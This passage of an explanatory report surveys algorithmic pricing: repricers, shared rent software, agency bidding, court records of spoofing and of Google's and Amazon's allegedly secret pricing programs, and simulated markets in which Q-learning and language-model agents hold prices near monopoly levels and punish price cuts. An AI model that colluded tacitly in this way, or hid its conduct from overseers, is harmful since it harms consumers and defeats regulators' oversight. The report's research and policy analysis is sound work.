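The data also don't show which program each station used. Clark and Ershov note that if local rivals bought the same product, and it pooled their data, the software firm could have acted as a hub, coordinating them. In that case, the stations' programs would not have been independent.

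### Price cycles on Amazon

Many sellers on Amazon use repricers, programs that reset a price whenever a rival's price changes. Amazon displays one offer prominently for each product, usually one of the cheapest, so a few cents can decide who makes the sale. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that repricers lowered prices at first. Sellers who started using one cut their own prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent.

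Software firms then added "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. Suppose two sellers of the same shoe each pay $10 a pair. If each seller's pricing program undercuts the other by $1, the price falls to $10 and stays there. Suppose the first seller then adds a rule that its price jumps back to $20 whenever undercutting would take it below $15. The second seller's program, still set to charge $1 less than its rival, raises its price from $15 to $19. The two programs undercut each other down to $15, and the cycle repeats. Over a full cycle, the lower of the two prices averages about $16.70. The second seller never intended to raise its price, but a rule to charge slightly less than a rival also raises the seller's price when the rival's price rises.

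When a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted resetting, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle will equal the monopoly price. Sellers tend to reset at night, when few people shop, so a high price loses them few sales.

Selection is a problem here as well, since sellers are likely to turn on resetting where price wars are worst, and some of those prices might have recovered anyway. Musolff got around this by using a technical fault in the repricing company's system, which sometimes became overloaded and skipped scheduled resets. Rivals charged more on days when the resets took place than on days when the system skipped them, which is good evidence that the resets themselves raised prices. Cycling was rare, however, even among products with at least one seller using a repricer.

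These repricers mostly follow fixed rules, like the programs in the booksellers' price spiral, but here each seller also sets a maximum price. The Sling, a website on competition policy, notes that the repricers don't obviously share sensitive data among sellers, yet their makers advertise that they "avoid price wars". The US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon itself used a program called Project Nessie, covered in the next section, to raise prices where it expected rivals to follow.

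### When one seller is faster than another

Prices can also rise merely because one seller updates its prices more often than others, even without matching, resets or learning. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, followed the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

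A small example shows why speed matters. Two shops sell similar medicines that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells 120 packs a week, minus 20 for every dollar of its own price, plus 10 for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each earns the most by charging $4 when the other does too. Now suppose one shop sets its price on Sunday, and the other sees it and responds within the hour.

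| | Price | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both shops, setting prices together | $4.00 | $320 |
| Slow shop | $4.29 | $321 |
| Fast shop | $4.07 | $332 |

The slow shop knows that if it set a low price on Sunday, the fast shop would respond with a low price too, so it would win few extra customers. It therefore charges more, and the fast shop's best response is also to charge more than before. Both shops earn more because customers pay higher prices. The fast shop looks like the more aggressive competitor because its price is the lower one.

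Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the five retailers and estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent. They observed the price gaps, but they estimated the 5 percent by comparing the market with a simulated one in which all five retailers set prices at the same time. Slower retailers may also charge more for other reasons, such as having more loyal customers.

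Sellers can pay for faster repricing. MacKay and Brown (2021) told the UK competition authority that Repricer.com charged $249 a month to respond to rivals within 90 seconds and $79 a month for hourly repricing, so two customers of the same firm can reprice at different speeds. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes this kind of harm as in some respects more serious than collusion, because a single firm with a better algorithm can start it.

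Brown and MacKay also suggest another explanation for the German results. Margins may have risen where all stations adopted pricing programs because each program was committed to responding to the others in a fixed way. In their model, such commitments can keep prices as high as a cartel's without any threat of punishment. Drivers would pay the higher margin under either explanation, but if Brown and MacKay are right, a regulator looking for programs that had learned to punish price cuts might find none.

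### Landlords who use the same software

RealPage sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, the software collects landlords' data on occupancy, lease renewals, discounts and rents, including rents charged by other landlords who use it. Property managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of its recommendations.

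Pricing software such as RealPage's can raise rents if it doesn't count renters as lost when they move to another client's building. Suppose a rent increase would drive ten renters out of a building, and four of them would move to buildings owned by other RealPage clients. The landlord would lose ten renters, but the clients as a group would lose only six. A program that maximizes the group's profit will therefore recommend a higher rent than one that maximizes the landlord's. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) write in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that it remains unclear whose profit RealPage's software maximizes.

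They tried to infer the answer from rents and occupancy in the 50 largest American metropolitan markets from 2005 to 2019. Unlike the German researchers, they knew which software most users had, because they collected the names of adopters from press releases, conference surveys and archived web pages. For most of the period, RealPage's YieldStar and a rival product called LRO dominated the market with similar shares.

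The software helped landlords respond to the market. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, its users charged lower rents than other landlords and filled more apartments. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and left more apartments empty. Coordination could explain part of the higher rents in the recovery, but not the lower rents in the recession.

Calder-Wang and Kim also compared neighborhoods. Where more buildings used the same pricing software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. The share of buildings using the other software made no significant difference. Faster responses to the market should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, so they alone can't produce this pattern, but rising costs across a whole neighborhood could.

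To account for costs, the researchers estimated how renters choose among apartments, then calculated what landlords' costs would have been under each theory. If a theory is right, the costs it implies should be unrelated to certain local market features that have no reason to affect them. Before RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, this test favored joint profit maximization among users of the same software over separate profit maximization, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software. After the purchase, the test for coordination across all users was also not significant, which fits other evidence that RealPage kept the two systems separate for some time.

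The estimated effect is $25 per apartment per month across 4.2 million apartments, or $1.26 billion a year, somewhat less than the paper's own figure of about $1.5 billion. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost much higher, at an average of $70 a month in affected apartments. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, in an analysis on PYMNTS, think a small effect makes sense. When nearly every apartment is full, a building has little room for renters driven away by a rival's high rent, so the two landlords barely compete and have little to gain by coordinating.

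The study's data record each building's manager only as of 2019, and rents only once a year. Calder-Wang and Kim also stress that a result consistent with joint profit maximization doesn't show how that outcome came about or whether it was legal. Pooled data can change rents even if each landlord uses the data only for its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), aims to separate this effect from collusion.

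### The RealPage settlement and state laws

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that the company had "engaged in an unlawful scheme to decrease competition among landlords". The two sides settled in November 2025. The settlement bars RealPage's software from using competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends rents, and lets the company train its models on such data only if the data is at least twelve months old. RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement includes no fine or admission of wrongdoing. Lawsuits by states and lawsuits against other software companies continued.

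McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law doesn't deal adequately with such arrangements and that new laws should target their essential features. California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers any pricing algorithm that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. New York's law, in effect since December 2025, covers only housing and forbids landlords to set rents with software that recommends rents by pooling several owners' data. Melville (2025) also discusses restrictions in Connecticut and reports that more than half of all states have introduced bills on algorithmic rent pricing.

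These laws fit RealPage much better than the petrol stations. Two owners who each run their own program, share no data and never communicate don't use a common algorithm that the laws could prohibit. Clark and Ershov write that in most jurisdictions, a firm can legally adopt pricing software on its own even if prices rise as a result. As possible remedies, they mention prohibiting particular pricing rules and testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them.

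The term "algorithmic collusion" hides this difference. Fisher (2025) notes that some writers use it only for programs that learn to avoid competition without being instructed to, while others use it for any way in which pricing algorithms undermine competition. In the narrower sense, RealPage is poor evidence because its clients shared software, and Amazon's repricers are poor evidence because most follow rules that people chose. Of these cases, only the German study may show independent programs learning to coordinate, though the stations may have used the same product. In the experiments with Q-learning and language-model sellers discussed later, researchers can at least guarantee that the programs are separate.

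### One agency bidding for rival advertisers

Sharing an adviser can also lower prices, if the clients are buyers. Advertisers on Google bid for places beside search results, and many leave the bidding to a marketing agency that also represents their competitors. *From mad men to maths men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2021) examines how this affects auction prices.

Suppose a search page has two advertising slots. The top slot brings 100 clicks and the second brings 60. A click is worth $10 to advertiser A, $8 to B and $3 to C. For each click, a winner pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it. C bids its full $3, so B can take the second slot at $3 a click and make 60 × ($8 − $3), or $300. B would make the same from the top slot at $5 a click, so it bids $5. A bids more than $5 and takes the top slot, so A pays $500 and B pays $180.

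Now one agency represents both A and C. It lowers C's bid to $1, and C loses nothing because it was not going to win a slot. The second slot is then worth 60 × ($8 − $1), or $420, to B. B would make the same amount from the top slot at $3.80 a click, so it lowers its bid to $3.80. A pays $380 instead of $500, and B pays $60 instead of $180. Google's revenue from the page falls from $680 to $440. B is not part of the coalition and need not know that it exists. In their plain-language account of the research, Decarolis and Rovigatti describe this as a chain reaction in which one lower bid leads outsiders to bid less too.

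They tested the idea on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. Simply comparing keywords would be misleading, because popular ones may attract both high bids and large agencies. They therefore studied mergers between agencies. When agencies merge, usually for reasons unrelated to any single keyword, advertisers that had separate bidders may come to share one. They estimate that the average rise in concentration from such mergers reduced Google's revenue by about 11 percent.

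Weaker rivalry may explain only part of the reduction. Larger agencies also pool more data and automate more of their bidding, and a better-informed bidder wastes less money even if none of its clients compete with each other. Agencies can also have the opposite effect by bringing new advertisers to the auctions and bidding on more keywords.

### The people whose attention is for sale

Decarolis and Rovigatti measured what advertisers paid, not what people saw, and a large change in ad prices can leave what people see unchanged. In the example above, A has the top slot and B the second both before and after the agency lowers C's bid. Someone who searches therefore sees the same advertisements in the same order, although Google earns 35 percent less.

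It can also affect them indirectly. Advertisers might buy more clicks if clicks are cheaper, and Google might add advertising slots or raise its minimum bids to recover the lost revenue. The 11 percent estimate doesn't distinguish among these outcomes.

Buyers might gain when advertisers bid less. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) considers sellers whose programs choose both prices and advertising bids. If the programs learn to bid less against one another, each seller's costs fall, and prices can fall too. In Amazon data, greater use of algorithms went with lower prices for products that are hard for shoppers to compare. Ron Berman, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, says advertising matters more for products such as toothpaste, while people compare electronics more carefully. The Amazon finding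 is a correlation, and the study inferred the use of algorithms, as the German study did.

The pricing studies are closer to people's experience, since drivers and renters pay the higher prices themselves. How far the results apply to feeds and notifications depends on what rivals can see. Petrol stations' pricing programs can match each other's prices because each receives the other's within minutes. A shopping app can't detect how many messages a rival sent to the same phone, so it can't promptly match an increase or a reduction. Coordination by matching therefore seems less likely between such apps than between sellers with public prices. But if two rival apps bought their notification software from the same company, that company could know what both were sending, much as RealPage knew its clients' rents.

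## Court and enforcement records of concealed tactics

Petrol prices in Germany are public, but in many other settings an optimizer earns more if others can't see what it is doing. One reason is that rivals can exploit a plan they can see. If fast traders had known the mutual fund's plan before the 2010 flash crash, they could have sold first and bought back more cheaply while the fund was still selling. The other reason is that people may stop an effect they can see, as somebody did with the price of the fly book.

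The effect of secrecy depends on whom a company or trader is hiding from. Hiding plans from rivals is often lawful and can protect customers, as it would have protected the fund's investors. Hiding a rule from the people it affects, such as shoppers or advertisers, takes away their chance to bargain or leave. Hiding conduct from authorities lets it continue when they would otherwise stop it. One secret can have all these effects, because a company can't easily tell its customers something without its rivals and regulators finding out.

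Most of the detailed evidence of concealment comes from court files, which mix established facts with accusations. The trader Navinder Sarao admitted what he did. A judge has ruled against Google's advertising business, but several accusations about its secret programs remain unproven. The case against Amazon has not yet gone to trial.

### Hidden orders and false orders

Exchanges show traders how much others are offering to buy and sell at each price. Someone who openly offered 50,000 shares would probably drive the price down before selling many of them. Exchanges therefore let traders display only part of an order, say 500 shares, with another 500 displayed once those have sold. Large investors also use private trading venues, often called dark pools, which don't display orders before a trade. Both practices are legal. They hide how much an investor wants to trade, but any order that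 others can see is a real offer.

Spoofers, by contrast, place orders they intend to cancel, creating a false appearance of supply or demand. Such orders can mislead software as well as people, because many trading programs compare the orders waiting on each side of the market. A common measure is (B − S)/(B + S), where B is the number of contracts in buy orders and S the number in sell orders. With 10,000 contracts on each side, the measure is zero. If a spoofer adds false sell orders for 2,500 contracts, it falls to about −0.11. A program that sells whenever the measure drops below −0.1 will now sell, although the genuine orders haven't changed.

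The false orders in this example make up 20 percent of the sell side. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted that his averaged more than that while he ran his main spoofing program on the day of the flash crash. The program usually placed five sell orders at different prices, the nearest typically at least two price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved all five orders, usually within half a second, to keep them from being filled. Sarao could then buy at the price his false orders had pushed down. He switched the program on about 3,653 times, placing 19,888 orders.

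A second program helped keep Sarao's false orders from being filled when they were at or near the best price. The exchange filled orders at the same price first come, first served. Whenever another trader joined the queue behind Sarao, the program added one contract to his order, which sent it to the back. He also placed 2,000-contract orders by hand, the largest size the exchange allowed, and canceled most of them within two seconds.

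Sarao admitted gaining at least $12.87 million, including $9.67 million from the first program, which made him an average of about $2,650 each time he switched it on. The E-mini's price moved in steps worth $12.50 a contract, so that average equals one step on about 212 contracts. The small average gain helps reconcile his plea with the finding by Aldrich and colleagues that he is highly unlikely to have caused the crash. Moving the price by one step can earn a trader millions over thousands of attempts, but it is far too small a move to explain a fall of nearly 5 percent. His guilty plea also did not require proof that he had caused the crash. He pleaded guilty to two of 22 counts, and the spoofing count concerned a single morning in March 2014, when he placed sell orders worth about $140 million and later canceled them all.

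The scheme Sarao admitted to ran from January 2009 to April 2014. Prosecutors charged him in February 2015, and he fought extradition for a year before pleading guilty in November 2016, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016). The charges came almost five years after the crash, and he kept spoofing for nearly four of those years. He was only the second person convicted of criminal spoofing in American futures markets, according to Reuters' *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). The futures regulator, the CFTC, separately sought more than $38 million and a permanent trading ban, according to Eastern Eye's *‘Flash crash’ trader Navinder Sarao guilty of spoofing and wire fraud*.

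The exchange had a record of every order from those years. But honest traders also cancel many orders as prices change, so investigators had to show that Sarao meant to cancel his when he placed them. He misled them about this too. In May 2014, in answers to questions that the CFTC had sent through the British regulator, he claimed that he "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, although he had placed nearly 20,000 of them by then.

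### Secret programs in advertising auctions

A spoofer deceives traders who know the exchange's rules, but the company that runs an exchange can hide the rules themselves. Google owns a tool that advertisers use to bid, an exchange called AdX that holds auctions, and DFP, software that publishers use to sell advertising space. A group of states led by Texas alleges that Google secretly changed the auctions to favor its own services. The examples below use invented prices for a thousand views of an advertisement.

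Google began Project Bernanke in 2013. According to Carrier Management's (2021) summary of the states' complaint, a 2015 version dropped the second-highest bids from publishers' auctions, and Google pooled the resulting money and used it to raise the bids of advertisers who used its buying tool.

Suppose two of Google's advertisers bid $10 and $8 for space on a news site, and an outside bidder offers $5. In a second-price auction, the winner pays $8, which goes to the site if we ignore fees. If Google drops the $8 bid but still charges the winner $8, the site gets $5 and the other $3 goes into a pool. In the next auction, on another site, a rival's advertiser bids $7 and Google's best advertiser bids $6. Google raises its advertiser's bid to $8 and wins at a price of $7. The advertiser pays $6, and the remaining $1 comes from the pool.

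Over both auctions, the two sites receive $12 instead of $14, the rival's advertiser wins nothing, and $2 remains in the pool. The second site earns a dollar more than it would without the program, so it would find no reason to complain in its own accounts. The first site would need to see the missing bid to know what it had lost. The states also accuse Google of misrepresenting the kind of auction it was running. Techdirt's *States' 3rd Amended Antitrust Complaint Against Google Looks A Lot More Damning* treats this as one of the most serious claims in the case.

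According to the trade publication AdExchanger, Dynamic Revenue Share adjusted Google's fee so that its exchange, AdX, won more auctions. Suppose Google normally keeps 20 percent, and a publisher has a $10 offer from another exchange. A $12 bid on AdX would leave the publisher $9.60, so the other exchange should win. If Google cuts its fee to 16 percent for this sale, the publisher gets $10.08 and AdX wins. Google can then take 24 percent of another $12 bid that has no close competitor, which brings its average fee back to 20 percent. The publisher gains on the first sale but gets $19.20 from the two sales instead of $19.60.

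Google would have to know what the other exchange was offering to cut its fee by just enough. A policy called Last Look let AdX see rivals' best offer before making its own. In PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026), rival advertising firms allege that Google used the variable fee to strengthen that advantage.

The states allege that Google used a program called Reserve Price Optimization to set a separate minimum price for each advertiser, based on her past bids. Suppose an advertiser values a thousand views at $10 and the next-highest bid is $4. In an ordinary second-price auction, she can safely bid $10, because she will pay only $4. If Google has learned that she usually bids about $10 and sets her minimum at $9, she pays $9. Had advertisers known that their bids would affect their later minimums, they could have bid less, and the program would have earned Google less.

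An advertiser's bidding software would have had the same difficulty, since a minimum price based on its own earlier bids can look like stronger competition. Hidden rules can also mislead outside researchers. Paes Leme and colleagues showed that the auction format can affect whether autobidders settle into stable bidding, so a researcher who trusted the announced format might draw the wrong conclusion.

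Texas (2024) and the other states argued in a brief that all three programs broke state laws against deceptive trade practices. They also had to argue that they had not sued too late, a common difficulty when conduct stays hidden for years. Google says the states misunderstand how Project Bernanke worked, and a spokesperson called the complaint "riddled with inaccuracies", according to ChannelNews' *Texas Files Updated Antitrust Suit Against Google*.

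### The federal ruling against Google

The federal government and another group of states brought a separate case in Virginia under antitrust law, which a company can break without deceiving anyone. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology and had unlawfully tied AdX to DFP. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), the policies that strengthened Google's position included Last Look; First Look, which gave AdX the first chance to buy; and the Unified Pricing Rules, which prevented publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for other buyers.

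Publishers could hardly have followed Google's Unified Pricing Rules without knowing about them, so a dominant company doesn't need to keep every tactic secret. The antitrust ruling didn't decide whether Bernanke or Google's other secret programs were deceptive under state law.

The government and the states asked the court to make Google sell AdX and DFP. Judge Brinkema refused on September 2, 2026, and set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). She wrote in her opinion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). Google must instead let rival services connect to its own on equal terms, and its tool for advertisers may not favor AdX when bidding.

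Some of the remedies deal with secrecy. Google agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work and to give competitors and customers more data, according to the Department of Justice (2026). But the court did not make Google publish the code that runs DFP's auctions. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, though the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen. In mid-September, the department was still considering its options.

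The committee's access to the software may matter more than the disclosure. A description of an auction can go out of date with the next software update, and publishers can't tell from their payments whether it is still accurate. Montoya notes that the judge gave little weight to evidence that Google had devised new tactics whenever it dropped a policy its customers found unfair. If Google did so again, outsiders might take years to notice, as they did with Bernanke.

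### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states and territories sued Amazon in the fall of 2023. Most of the case concerns monopolization, but the law firm BCLP explains that the claim about Project Nessie, a secret pricing algorithm, rests instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act and similar state laws.

The FTC alleges that Amazon created an algorithm called Nessie after learning that other stores' pricing programs followed its prices, according to Courthouse News. Nessie identified products whose prices at other stores would rise if Amazon raised its own. According to Publishers Weekly (2023), the FTC alleges that the algorithm then raised Amazon's prices for those products and kept them high once other stores had followed.

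Predicting the rivals' response would be valuable because it would reduce the number of failed price increases. Suppose Amazon and another store each sell 100 lamps a day at $20, and each lamp costs them $15, so Amazon earns $500 a day. If Amazon raises its price to $22, the other store follows, and both sell 95 lamps, Amazon earns $665. If the other store stays at $20 and Amazon's sales fall to 60, Amazon earns $420, which is $80 a day less than before, and can go back to $20 the next day.

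The other store's program would only be matching a competitor's price, as its owner intended, so the owner would have little reason to suspect anything. Comparing prices usually protects shoppers, but here they would find both stores charging $22, which would make the higher price look normal.

The FTC alleges that Amazon began testing the pricing algorithm in 2010 and paused it during Prime Day sales and the holiday shopping season, when the public and the media paid more attention (Insurance Journal, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), the FTC dates the algorithm's deployment to 2014 and alleges that Amazon switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. In 2018, it set prices for items that shoppers viewed more than 400 million times. Amazon estimated that the algorithm brought in $334 million in additional profit that year, including almost $57 million from books, and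 more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. These figures leave out what customers overpaid at stores that followed Amazon's prices, so if the estimates are right, the total cost to shoppers may have been larger.

The FTC claims that Amazon switched Nessie back on "when it thinks that no one is watching". If so, a regulator who checked prices only during major sales, when Nessie was off, would have missed its effect. But a retailer also has an ordinary reason not to raise prices while it is advertising discounts, so the timing alone doesn't establish Amazon's motive. Economists could use the pauses to estimate Nessie's effect, much as Musolff used skipped price resets, but prices during Prime Day and the holidays are unusual for other reasons too.

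Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle said in a statement published by GeekWire that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes this tool", Nessie. He said Amazon had used it to stop price matching from producing unsustainably low prices. According to Doyle, it ran for a few years on some products, "didn't work as intended", and was scrapped. However, the FTC alleges that Nessie raised prices on products Amazon was already selling at a profit and that Amazon had called the project "an incredible success". Amazon's cost and price records should show whether the products were profitable before Nessie raised their prices. The trial had not yet begun in September 2026, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

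### Evidence from lawsuits

The economists who studied German petrol stations had to guess from price movements which stations used pricing software. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over its internal messages, its profit estimates and the dates on which it switched a program on. These records can reveal what the company knew and intended, which price data rarely can, because an increase meant to get rivals to raise their prices may look the same as one caused by higher costs.

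Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common concealment is. The best-hidden tactics never reach court because nobody suspects them, and authorities choose cases that they consider important and think they can win. Complaints are also one-sided, because lawyers quote the most damaging messages they find. Many cases, including the federal one against RealPage, settle before a judge decides what happened. Important records may also be missing. Rosenblatt reported for the Seattle Times that the FTC alleges Amazon executives destroyed two years of communications it had requested.

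People designed nearly all the concealment in these cases. Sarao started his spoofing programs with a mouse click and wrote the misleading email himself. The states allege that Google chose to keep its auction programs secret, and the FTC alleges that Amazon chose when to pause Nessie. None of these records describes software that began to hide its behavior merely because hiding raised its score. To find out whether that happens, researchers need experiments in which they know exactly what instructions and rewards the system received.

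## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets

In a simulated market, researchers write every instruction and set every reward. They can also save the simulation, change one price and run it again. But the simulated customers buy according to a formula the researchers chose.

### Q-learning sellers

Most of this research builds on a 2020 experiment by the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. Two sellers set prices at the same moment, round after round, and both use Q-learning. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes this method as a table with an entry for every pair of a situation and an action. In the pricing game, the situation is the last round's prices and the action is the next price. Each entry estimates how much profit that price will bring, now and later. After each round, the program moves the entry for the price it has just charged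 part of the way toward

profit in this round + δ × best entry for the new situation,

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry, but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes. Nothing in the table refers to an agreement or a punishment.

Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply. At a price of p, a seller's appeal to customers is exp((2 − p)/0.25). Its share of sales is its own appeal divided by the sum of both sellers' appeal and 1, where the 1 stands for buying nothing. In the one-round Nash equilibrium, both charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93 and earn 0.337 from each. Calvano and colleagues score the outcome as

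Δ = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223),

which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. When Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran such sellers again, Δ was 0.86.

Sellers can score high without coordinating if they have simply failed to learn that a lower price would earn them more. Calvano and colleagues therefore let the programs finish learning, forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, and observed how the other responded. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and earn 0.33 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.63 earns 0.37 in that round. A rival that maximized only its next round's profit would respond with a cut 29 to 44 percent as large. Tran and Yu's Q-learning sellers responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, which would put the rival's price at about 1.58. If the first seller then went straight back to 1.81, it would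 earn only 0.20 in that round, so it would lose much more than it had gained from the cut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the sellers in the original experiment punished the cut and then returned to the high price.

Critics objected that the learning, which took about a million price changes, was too slow to matter, but learning speed varies a great deal. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) timed several standard learning programs in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Pairs of programs that learned only from the results of their own prices took a median of 600,000 rounds to settle, or 68 years at one change an hour. Pairs that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 rounds, or about 14 months.

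But the fast learners and most of the slow ones settled near the competitive price. Lee describes a related dispute over whether Q-learning sellers coordinate or just stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. In Calvano's game, the forced price cut is evidence against the second explanation, but it doesn't show that sellers using other learning methods would also coordinate.

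### Language-model sellers

Language models don't need the long training because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2026) put two agents running GPT-4, a 2023 model, into Calvano's market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment in detail. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written the round before, and then set a price. It wasn't given the demand formula and couldn't send messages.

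The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agents to maximize long-run profit. One warned them against actions that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged exploration, including risky or aggressive pricing, and mentioned that a price below the competitor's would sell more. Over the last 50 rounds, agents under both sets charged prices and earned profits above the competitive level. Agents given the warning charged more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their profits were closer to the monopoly level. They already knew that lower prices sell more, so the reminder in the other set added no information. It apparently changed which considerations the agents acted on.

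To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for the phrases "price war" and "pricing war". Most of the sentences they found were about avoiding a price war, and such sentences were more common under the instructions that led to higher prices. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and continued from there. Prices were significantly higher than in the original runs.

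This is good evidence that notes about price wars raise prices, but it doesn't show that a rival would have started one. Fish and colleagues also found that each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu point out that this also happens between sellers that only maximize their current profit, since they partly match each other's price cuts.

Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs for each set of instructions. With the warning about profitability, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the encouragement to explore, only 29 percent ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. As with the earlier model, the wording of the instructions affected prices, but the encouragement to explore no longer led to high prices.

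### Sellers that differ

In the main experiments of Calvano and Fish, rivals were copies of each other, but real shops buy different software and have different aims. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested which differences affect collusion, starting with differences in patience.

The earlier example of two apps sending notifications shows why patience might matter. Each app gets 30 minutes of use if both send one notification and 25 if both send three, while an app that sends three alone gets 40. Suppose that if one app switches to three, the other responds by sending three every evening from then on. The app that switches gains 10 minutes the first evening and loses 5 on each later evening. If each evening counts for δ times as much as the one before, the future loss is worth 5δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 10 only if δ is above 2/3. This condition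 applies to each app separately, so the restraint ends if δ is below 2/3 for either app.

Keppo and colleagues used agents running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and set their patience by telling them how far ahead to maximize profit. They varied data access by giving one agent less of its competitor's price history. The table shows how far above the competitive level prices ended up.

| Sellers | Price increase |
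|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
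| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences weakened coordination. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one was an exception, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. The jump with three sellers is surprising, since more competitors usually mean lower prices. Part of the jump may come from measuring prices against the competitive price, which falls when sellers join a market.

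Lee's experiment gives a different impression. Each market had four sellers, which used the cheapest current models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations, in which all four sellers used the same model, two used one model and two used another, or each used a different model. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Sellers have an incentive to undercut each other, because one that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

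Four Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring over competition, four Gemini sellers 72 percent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. Four GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying. A market with two GPT sellers never settled, whichever model ran the other two.

Mixing models didn't reduce coordination in general. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest price, earned more than expected from the single-model markets, and those that included Claude, which lowered its price when its rivals lowered theirs, earned less. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less profitable than the average single-model market. Within the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini raised the price and the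 others charged a few cents less. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. An authority that pursued the seller leading the price increase would therefore have targeted one that earned less than two of its followers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Keppo and colleagues mostly weakened coordination by changing what a seller wanted or could see, which both affect whether threats of punishment work. Lee changed only the model, and in Keppo's study, the pair that differed only in model size also kept prices high. The results for four sellers are also closer than they look, because Keppo and colleagues measure prices while Lee measures profits. In Lee's market, prices 11 percent above the competitive level would capture about 29 percent of the monopoly gain, close to the 24 percent Lee found for DeepSeek, the model family that Keppo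 and colleagues used. This comparison is rough because customers in the two studies may not respond to prices in the same way.

Prices also depend on how a company connects a model to the market. Bichler and colleagues tested one design in which the model sets a price every round after reading the full history, including the rival's prices. Two such agents kept prices high even when the cheaper seller got every customer. In another design, the model reads a summary of its own profits every 25 rounds and writes down how often to charge each price until the next update. Two of these agents moved toward the competitive price, because failed attempts at a high price made them less likely to try it again.

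When the researchers mixed agents with different designs, one sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge just below it. The first then briefly cut its price to win some sales, or jumped back to the highest price allowed. This resembles the price resetting that Musolff found among Amazon sellers, except that nobody had written a rule telling these agents to reset.

### Prohibitions and penalties

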